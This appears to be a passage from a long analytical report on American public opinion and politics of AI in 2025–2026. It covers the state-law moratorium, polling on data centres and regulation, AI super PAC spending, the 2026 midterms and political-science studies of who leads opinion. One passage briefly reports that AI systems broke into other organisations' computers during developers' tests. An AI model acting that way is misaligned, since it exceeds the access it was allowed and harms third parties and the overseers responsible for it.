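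The moratorium's opponents then widened the conflict, as Schattschneider would predict of the losing side. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress against it. More than 260 state legislators followed, then 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups, unions, musicians and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also opposed it, as did conservative populists such as Steve Bannon, who distrusted the technology companies. Most of these opponents wanted to keep state laws on deepfakes, children's safety and the use of artists' voices, rather than to gain protection from extinction. The state officials also wanted to keep their own powers.

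In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, agreed with him on a five-year version with exceptions. She withdrew her support a day later because she thought it would still shield companies from laws protecting children. Without her, the moratorium had too little support. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed removing it, and early on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to do so. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz voted with the majority once he had lost, so the tally greatly overstates how many senators had opposed the moratorium from the start.

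Elected officials and organised groups therefore stopped the moratorium without voters' direct involvement, and most voters had probably never heard of the clause. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the moratorium, found about three voters against it for each one in favour, but the pollsters had to explain the proposal in the question first. Voters may still have influenced the outcome because politicians anticipated their reaction. Blackburn announced a month later that she was running for governor of Tennessee, and few candidates there would want an opponent to say that they had helped technology companies at the expense of children and country singers. Key called this latent opinion, which requires only that a politician can imagine an opponent campaigning on the issue.

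## AI becomes an election issue, mid-2025 to December 2026

In July 2025, the Senate voted to leave state AI laws in force. By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, candidates for governor were promising to halt construction of data centres, which house the computers that companies use to train and run AI. Two rival donor networks had spent well over $100 million on the elections. Pollsters had also repeated several of their questions, so their results show which opinions had changed.

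### What moved in the polls

Most Americans said they wanted AI regulated before many of them considered it a political priority. In spring 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that large majorities in both parties supported broad federal powers over AI. Of the 1,202 adults the program surveyed in July and August 2025, 79% favoured government certification of AI, according to RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025). The program's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 78% of people nationally favoured requiring AI to pass a government test before it makes decisions about matters such as hiring or insurance claims.

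Navigator Research's *2025 Wrapped* (2025), a survey by progressive pollsters, asked 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 to choose the five most important issues for the President and Congress. Only 7% chose AI, while 57% chose inflation. Within a year, the share choosing AI in Navigator's polling had reportedly tripled to 21%.

Three other pollsters asked what people thought of AI itself. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compared surveys from the spring and summer of 2026. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated a question from March.

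| Question | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AI is one of the five most important issues (Navigator Research) | 7%, December 2025 | 21%, reported within a year |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |
| AI will affect the country badly over ten years (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
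| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | About two-thirds, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Extremely or very worried about AI (Fox News) | 56%, 2023 | 63%, December 2025 |

Worry about AI seems to have grown between 2023 and 2025 and then levelled off. Young adults' views changed most. According to Gallup figures cited by The Contrarian, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47%. During 2026, general views of AI and of regulation hardly changed, while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found a similar trend among registered voters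 up to April.

### How firm these opinions were

Many voters had come to care about AI, but very few chose it when they could pick only one issue. A politician who knew this would be less impressed by the rise from 7% to 21%. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of likely voters in competitive districts chose AI as the top priority for Congress that May. Puck (2026) found 2% nationally in July, or 4% including second choices, compared with 45% for the cost of living.

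Opinion on data centres was not yet firm at the start of the campaign. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) reported in December that most people were barely paying attention. Two months later, *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) described a *Politico* poll in which people's views swung when interviewers linked the projects to President Trump. By July the opposition looked firmer. Annenberg gave people the option of neither supporting nor opposing a local data centre, but only 25% chose it, while 44% were strongly opposed.

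Support for regulation held up when pollsters mentioned a drawback. In the Maryland survey of 2025, between 59% and 69% of people agreed with arguments against stifling innovation, yet most still favoured certification. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% said yes. But slower development is a vague drawback, and many people want it anyway. None of these pollsters tested support as hard as the pollsters who pressed people on the cost of President Clinton's health plan.

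People were much less sure who should regulate AI. In Fox's December survey, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found in May that 77% thought federal action was extremely or very urgent, but slightly more people assigned a great deal of responsibility to the industry (54%) than to the federal government (51%). In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These answers are not necessarily contradictory, since someone can hold a company responsible without trusting it. They suggest that most people firmly wanted regulation but had not settled on what it should look like.

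Annenberg's steady totals for harm and regulation do not settle the matter, because none of these pollsters published the results of Converse's test.

### Power bills, jobs and loss of control

Opposition to data centres came mostly from concerns other than an AI takeover. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers describe asking 1,000 adults in August 2026 for their reasons in their own words. The environment came up most often, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%. Broad distrust of AI and its makers accounted for 13%, and utility bills for 10%.

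Prompting makes a large difference. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* reports that 77% were worried about the effect on electricity costs when interviewers raised the subject. Presumably many of them were sincere but thought of other reasons first, as Zaller's model would predict.

Dislike of data centres and dislike of AI only partly overlap. Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre, close to the 64% of non-users who did. People who find a chatbot useful can still object to a data centre's noise and water use.

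ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that 41% of employed people in Annenberg's spring survey feared losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 50% to 32%.

Over the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. But when they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life had barely changed since March, so the disclosures do not seem to have altered people's overall judgement of AI.

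Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll taken shortly before the election by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main concern was self-driving trucks taking his job, and then mentioned *The Terminator*. Fear of losing control of AI was therefore common, but it was seldom people's main concern, and no published poll shows that it decided many votes.

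Evidence from other countries suggests that worry about AI is widespread but the revolt against data centres is not. Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults from the week of the American elections. In the survey, 18% said fears that AI could escape human control were definitely justified and another 41% said they were probably justified, a total of 59% that the newspaper rounded up to "more than 60%". Older Russians were more fearful than young ones, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60.

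In a 25-country Pew survey published in October 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea, so American opinion is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *The opposition to data centers* (2026), by the polling firm Public First (not the campaign network of the same name), called heavy opposition to data centers "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment".

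### What the insiders did meanwhile

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories wanted a ban on developing machines that far exceed human abilities until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the statement made public consent a condition, but it gave no way to measure it.

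In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its influential safety framework and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Semafor* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. At the time, two-thirds of Americans thought the government was doing too little about AI, but hardly any of them can have had an opinion on the wording of one company's policy. Culpepper's quiet politics, in which businesses shape rules that the public isn't following closely, could thus continue even after AI had become a prominent issue.

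In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

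Most of the public already agreed with the general idea. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. But public concern had been high for months, so the summer's security failures are a likelier reason that Amodei wrote in September.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press and *Forbes* reported that it covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It was voluntary, like the promises companies made to President Biden in 2023, even though AI was prominent in the election five weeks away and 86% of the public wanted a requirement.

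### Two networks and a New York primary

The larger donors had begun to organise a year earlier. Their two networks worked mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wanted light national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

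Public First, which wanted stricter safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Technology wealth therefore paid for much of both sides. Neither side really represented voters who wanted less AI altogether, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI".

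Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was running in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is about two-fifths of what the networks spent on all primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally from Bores's defeat.

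The network also lost donors because of the victory. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman backed out of a second gift of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The same month, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another, more ordinary explanation is that money goes further in a safe district's primary than in November, because few people vote in the primary and it effectively chooses the member of Congress. Donors who want access also gain by supporting candidates who are sure to win.

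Leading the Future took one large risk, spending $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won the heavily Republican state.

In the first count after the election, Leading the Future still had the higher win rate, with 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress winning (85%), compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). But many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats. If, hypothetically, 36 of the 48 would have won without any help, the network's candidates won five of the other 12 races (42%). Even the correct split would not show what the money achieved, because many Republicans lost in a Democratic wave regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

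Spending totals differ for similar reasons. Public First claimed more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, for a total of at least $117 million. A tracker that Stan cites found $79 million across House and Senate seats. The larger figures probably include state races and general campaigning. Leading the Future, for instance, spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the winning Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

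### The November vote

Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. They also won the governorships of Texas and Georgia for the first time in decades, with candidates who promised to pause data centre construction, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

Some voters decided on data centres directly. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, gives the results of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large projects. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that restricted data centres, and an early tally had 33 measures passing with about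 a dozen still uncounted, so trackers evidently differed in what they included and when they stopped counting. More than half of the 41 contests were in Ohio, and places that hold such a vote have usually had a quarrel over a particular project. The results are strong evidence of how people react when someone proposes a data centre nearby, but weaker evidence of opinion across the country.

The subject's effect on the vote for Congress is harder to judge. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their choice and another 33% called them a major factor, a total of 56%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also puts the share at over half. The two findings are probably not independent, because American networks usually share an exit poll. Yet Brent Buchanan, who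 runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at the webinar covered by Mills that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%.

Both figures can be right. A voter who rates each issue separately can call prices, corruption and data centres all major factors. If she has to name the one issue that decided her vote, she will probably say prices, even if she blames data centres for part of her electricity bill. The figures also cover different subjects, since Buchanan's was for AI and NBC's was for data centres or, in the Free Press Journal's version, AI and data centres together. The 56% is best read as a generous upper limit on the share of votes the subject influenced, and the 1% as a lower limit.

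A survey reported in Talking Points Memo found that opponents of data centres preferred Democratic candidates for the House by 48% to 25%, and that opposition was still linked to preferring Democrats after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Because the survey interviewed people only once, it cannot show whether they chose a party for its position on data centres or adopted their party's position, the problem that Lenz studied. CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted Republican.

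Several politicians changed position after the public did. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but he stopped issuing new data centre permits in 2026 and still lost. Democratic leaders were also slow. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks on AI* (2025) reported in December that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, would not take a position on a renewed Republican attempt to block state AI laws. Axios found that some Democrats feared losing their remaining support in Silicon Valley.

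### Since the election

The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so by December its members had made promises but passed no laws. An opinion article in The Contrarian, by a researcher who wants regulation, described them as willing and eager to legislate. They will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed safety bill, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the results came in, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Stopping a bill also costs less than passing one, and the network had just over $20 million left.

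Trump did not retreat on data centres. Days after the vote he threatened to penalise American companies that build them overseas.

The Democrats' advantage may be narrower than their victory suggests. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll for the campaign group Climate Power that put them 21 points ahead on AI data centres among voters in competitive races. But on AI policy in general, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) in July that they agreed with neither party, and AP-NORC found in October that few people thought either party had an edge.

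Some Democrats are already preparing for the 2028 presidential election. According to an *Axios* report relayed by the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, a pro-regulation group called Who Decides brought together party strategists, unions and campaigners at a post-election meeting in San Francisco. They saw a poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early states. It found that 83% wanted the party's nominee to refuse money from AI companies, and 88% wanted the nominee to promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year. Primary voters are more committed than most voters, and the respondents did not come up with these proposals themselves. An organiser said the attendees left convinced that 2028 would be the "AI election".

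## Who led whom on AI: experiments and time-series evidence

An election shows what positions voters and politicians hold, but not which of them adopted those positions first. Some researchers have compared the timing of what the public and politicians wrote about AI. Others have shown randomly chosen people different messages and measured the effect.

### Tweets from the public and from Congress

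In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) compared about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, week by week from January 2017 to December 2019. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets that week, 22% above its usual level. When tweeting by Congress rose by one standard deviation, the public posted only 2.4% more. Schiff concluded that the public led Congress's attention to AI.

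The gap between 22% and 2.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing the two sides within the same week comes close to measuring the same correlation twice. In an invented example, the correlation is 0.3, Congress averages 7 tweets a week with a standard deviation of 5, and the public averages 31,000 with a standard deviation of 2,500. A rise of one standard deviation in the public's count would then go with 1.5 more tweets from Congress (21%), and a rise of one standard deviation in Congress's count would go with 750 more from the public (2.4%). These figures almost reproduce Schiff's results, although neither side is leading. The percentages differ because Congress tweeted so little that its weekly count varied widely relative to its average.

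Schiff's second model is a better test because it used each side's messages from the previous two weeks to predict the other's. Public tweets explained about 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and Congress had no comparable influence on the public.

Schiff also sorted the messages by subject. The public led Congress on innovation and the economy, but not detectably on ethics or on competition with other countries. Yet the share of Congress's AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress probably picked up the topic from someone other than the public. Academics and campaigners are the obvious candidates, but Schiff did not measure their messages separately. Congress posted only about two ethics tweets a week, which is too few to rule out a modest public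 influence.

In this study, "the public" means people who used the hashtag #AI before ChatGPT existed. Many of them probably worked with the technology or followed it closely, so they were more like Almond's attentive public than voters in general. News of an outside event could also have reached them a week before it reached Congress. The study is therefore decent evidence that Congress did not set the agenda alone, but weak evidence that ordinary citizens set it.

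The data end before the expert warnings of 2023. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that those warnings increased public interest in regulating AI, and that talking about extinction may be a poor way to mobilise people. If so, the experts reached presidents and prime ministers without first getting the public's attention.

### The message and the messenger

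An experiment that randomly varies both an argument and the person who makes it can separate their effects, which evidence about timing cannot do. Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed such an experiment for a representative American sample in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, with messages about racial bias, automation at work and large language models. Their abstract describes the design but gives no results, and Mitts (2025) still listed the study as a working paper in July 2025.

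*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports results from a similar experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, some read that it uses as much electricity as whole countries, and a control group read nothing. The researchers also varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to +100 (positive).

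The control group's average rating was 8.5. The favourable message raised the rating by about 21 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by about 29. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, rising by about 5 points after the unfavourable message and falling by about 4 after the favourable one, though the fall could have been due to chance. Who delivered the message clearly affected only one of the many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI.

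This resembles Guisinger and Saunders's finding that the content of a message matters more than its source when the parties have not yet divided over a subject. But the journalist in this experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions drew on scientific authority. A message from a senator or the head of an AI company would have been a harder test of that finding.

Reading any of the messages also made people rate themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment, by about 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Perhaps they had not realised how much there was to know. Their opinions are probably not firm yet, since a few sentences moved them this far and left people less sure of their knowledge.

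### Why politicians avoided AI, and whether the explanation survived 2026

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why parties said so little about AI when most people expected it to destroy jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Only 24% knew that chatbots work by prediction.

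The other participants read one of three statements, each by a different imaginary politician. An optimist promised growth and new jobs, a pessimist promised to protect workers, and a third politician presented both sides and promised a mixture of policies. Participants then said what they wanted politicians to do and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org.

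| Statement read | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

These changes are relative to the control group, in which 45% were willing to sign something. The statements had the most effect on people who had started with the opposite view, so they brought participants closer together. Kahan's experiment on nanotechnology had the reverse result, perhaps because his participants had heard so little about the subject that they had only their values to judge it by.

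Battiston and colleagues infer that politicians had good reasons to keep quiet about AI. Parties look for subjects that divide voters and bring out supporters, and talking about AI did neither. Nobody could be sure who would gain or lose from the technology, so no party knew which voters to appeal to.

The evidence on mobilisation is thin. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did so on the website, and the researchers could not link those signatures to the statements people had read. They questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, after Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen. By then, the statements no longer made any detectable difference to policy views.

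The researchers' explanation, published in March 2026, had proved wrong about what politicians would do by November. CBS News reports that Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns.

But the hypothetical politicians had talked about automation and jobs across a whole economy. The likely losers from a data centre are easier to identify, because they live near it and will hear the noise, so candidates no longer had to guess whom to court. The explanation may therefore still help explain why candidates built campaigns around data centres rather than a general threat to employment. Local opponents did not always seek a ban. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that some of the successful ballot measures only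 added approval or zoning rules.

The results in the table fit the 2026 campaign better than the researchers' conclusion does. The pessimistic statement increased demand for government action without making people less willing to sign a petition. A candidate therefore had something to gain by attacking AI, while one who defended it or tried to be fair to both sides risked discouraging people from acting.

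### A scandal as a test of quiet politics

*In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream* (Culpepper, Lee and Shandler, 2026) tests one way quiet politics might end. Culpepper and his colleagues asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about their politics, and later assigned some of them to read news coverage of the 2018 scandal in which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was found to have improperly obtained Facebook users' data. In all four countries, people who read the coverage became more supportive of regulating technology companies and thought the subject more important. The coverage also made them angry, which seems to account for part of the change. Those who thought the subject more important were also more willing to take political action about it.

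The researchers regard such scandals as focusing events, sudden episodes that draw attention to a problem and that elites find hard to control. The experiment supports the claim about attention more strongly than the claim about control, because reporters and editors decide how much coverage a scandal gets, and the researchers chose the articles used in the experiment.

The AI companies' security failures in the summer of 2026 were a rough test of the experiment's findings outside the laboratory. They barely changed the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good. This counts somewhat against the findings, but the survey question measured neither of the experiment's main outcomes, support for regulation and salience. Support for regulation was also already so high that it had little room to rise. Facebook's users may have been angrier because the data was theirs, whereas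 most Americans had no connection to the organisations that the AI systems broke into.

### Party lines without clear party leaders

If leaders shape opinion on AI, people should divide by party after the parties do. Sophie Borwein and four colleagues found signs of division among Americans and Canadians (6,056 people, according to the abstract of *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*). As Dolan (2026) describes the published study in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, the researchers asked what AI would do to prices, product quality and jobs, then used a statistical method to sort people into four groups by their patterns of answers. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to slow or stop job losses, and optimists preferred education and retraining. These beliefs matched people's existing political preferences.

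It is unclear how that match arose, since Jacobson and colleagues found no established party cues on AI among state legislators a few years earlier. People may have applied their older views about business and government to AI on their own. In a 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults, conducted before ChatGPT, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues found that values such as individualism and egalitarianism already helped to explain attitudes to AI (*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, 2022). News outlets could also have supplied the cues. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that outlets with different political leanings wrote about AI in different tones.

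A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a plan by Beatrice Magistro, one of Borwein's co-authors, to survey 2,000 Americans four times over 18 months, because no existing data tracks how these beliefs change. If she questions the same people each time, she could apply Lenz's test to see whether voters adopt their party's view of AI or move to the party that shares theirs.

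Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found almost no political division over the rules themselves. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed on whether safety or innovation came first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those that put innovation first. Preferences for government control and for international rules were only about a quarter as strong. Left-right ideology made no difference to any of these choices.

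Both studies could be right. Someone who fears losing their job and someone who admires technology companies may both choose "safety" when they give up nothing by doing so, then disagree about a tax on automation. Pooling data from seven countries could also hide opposite patterns in individual countries.

These surveys give little sign that the public simply copies the views of people with more power or status. Americans strongly preferred safety to innovation, although their government was emphasising innovation. Across the seven countries, people with high incomes, more education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents, and finds that the two groups have systematically different beliefs about how AI affects firms, consumers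 and workers. But people may not follow the views of well-paid managers or local politicians on AI, so these gaps do not rule out the influence of more prominent leaders.

### Zaller and the images people already had

The experiments fit Zaller's model well. He would expect a political statement to work by bringing certain considerations to mind, and its effect to disappear as people started thinking about other things. This seems to have happened to Battiston's participants. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. This resembles Zaller's mainstream effect but isn't the same, because knowledge of AI is different from attention to politics, and leaders in the seven countries did not all agree.

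The model explains opinion on data centres less well. Trump supported them, yet most Republicans opposed having one nearby, and the governor of Texas changed his policy after public opinion had turned. Local campaigners may have led opinion instead, but nobody has measured their influence.

AI also differs from most of the earlier technologies because people had images of it long before they used it. Hardly anyone in 1973 had heard of recombinant DNA, but people had watched films about murderous machines for decades before they used AI. In Zaller's terms, they already held many considerations about AI, so a new one should have less effect. A person who has never thought about a technology and hears one argument against it has only that argument to draw on when asked for an opinion. If the person already holds nine considerations about AI, five of them unfavourable, another unfavourable argument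 raises the chance of drawing on an unfavourable consideration only from 56% to 60%.

Brodeur's results fit this reasoning. The unfavourable message lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, but their rating of its effect on humanity by only about 11. The message was about the environment, so some of this difference would have appeared anyway. Still, experts will probably lead opinion more successfully on obscure aspects of AI, such as how to test a model, than on whether machines will take over, because films reached the public first on that question.

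### Culpepper and a year of rising salience

AI policy before mid-2025 fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics well. Few voters followed it, companies wrote their own safety policies, and governments relied on voluntary promises. The European Union and California passed binding rules, but these do not refute his account, because the companies were divided and California's fines are small for a leading developer.

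AI then became a more salient public issue within about a year, and business lost ground on only some issues. Developers lost most of the local votes on data centres, but the White House accord on AI models was still voluntary.

Legislatures may need more time, as Britain's Parliament did with embryo research. Or voters may follow one part of an issue and ignore the rest. A politician can win votes by promising to stop a data centre without learning what a company's safety framework contains, so the companies keep their advantage on that subject. Culpepper's theory would then need to be tested against the salience of a particular rule rather than of AI as a whole. If Congress passes costly rules for models in 2027 while voters are still mainly concerned about data centres, that would be evidence against even this narrower version.

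### Haas and experts who disagree in public

Haas expected uncertain governments to turn to specialists, and in 2023 several did. Britain's change of approach between March and June is the best example, because the same prime minister was in office throughout. But he had met the heads of the AI companies and also heard from scientists, so we can't tell from this case which group persuaded him. Congress's growing attention to AI ethics before 2020 also fits Haas's expectation, if academics and campaigners prompted it.

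Haas's account fits the AI experts' goals less well, because they did not share a policy aim and argued about policy in newspapers and on social media. Experts had disagreed about earlier technologies too, but at Asilomar they argued largely out of public view, and nearly all of them accepted the final text.

Because experts disagreed publicly, politicians could choose which ones to listen to, so the experts' influence depended on who had won the election. Haas would expect ideas to survive a change of government once specialists held official posts. The ideas did partly survive, since the testing institutes outlasted Biden's executive order.

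### Norm entrepreneurs who are also the regulated

Safety frameworks spread among companies much as norms spread among states in Finnemore and Sikkink's model. But norm entrepreneurs there usually persuade others to change their behavior. Henry Dunant, for example, did not command an army bound by the rules he proposed. Anthropic was trying to restrain itself as well as its competitors, and it stood to gain if governments adopted its policy as the standard.

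Molecular biologists had also written rules for themselves, but most of these scientists depended on grants that the NIH could withhold. The leading AI developers raised their money from investors and customers, so no government agency had the same power over them. A company could also rewrite its framework whenever competition made it inconvenient, as OpenAI did in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, whereas no member country could rewrite the Montreal Protocol alone.

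Both companies tied the looser terms to what their rivals might do. Finnemore and Sikkink would see this as a sign that the norm still existed, because people who feel free to ignore a standard don't bother to explain themselves. The surviving norm was weaker. It held that a developer should publish a framework and follow it, whatever it contains, which is roughly what California's law requires.

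They also expected governments to begin adopting a norm only once it had a strong domestic movement behind it. Europe and California wrote the frameworks into law without such a movement. When a mass movement did form in 2026, its main demand was to stop data centre construction.
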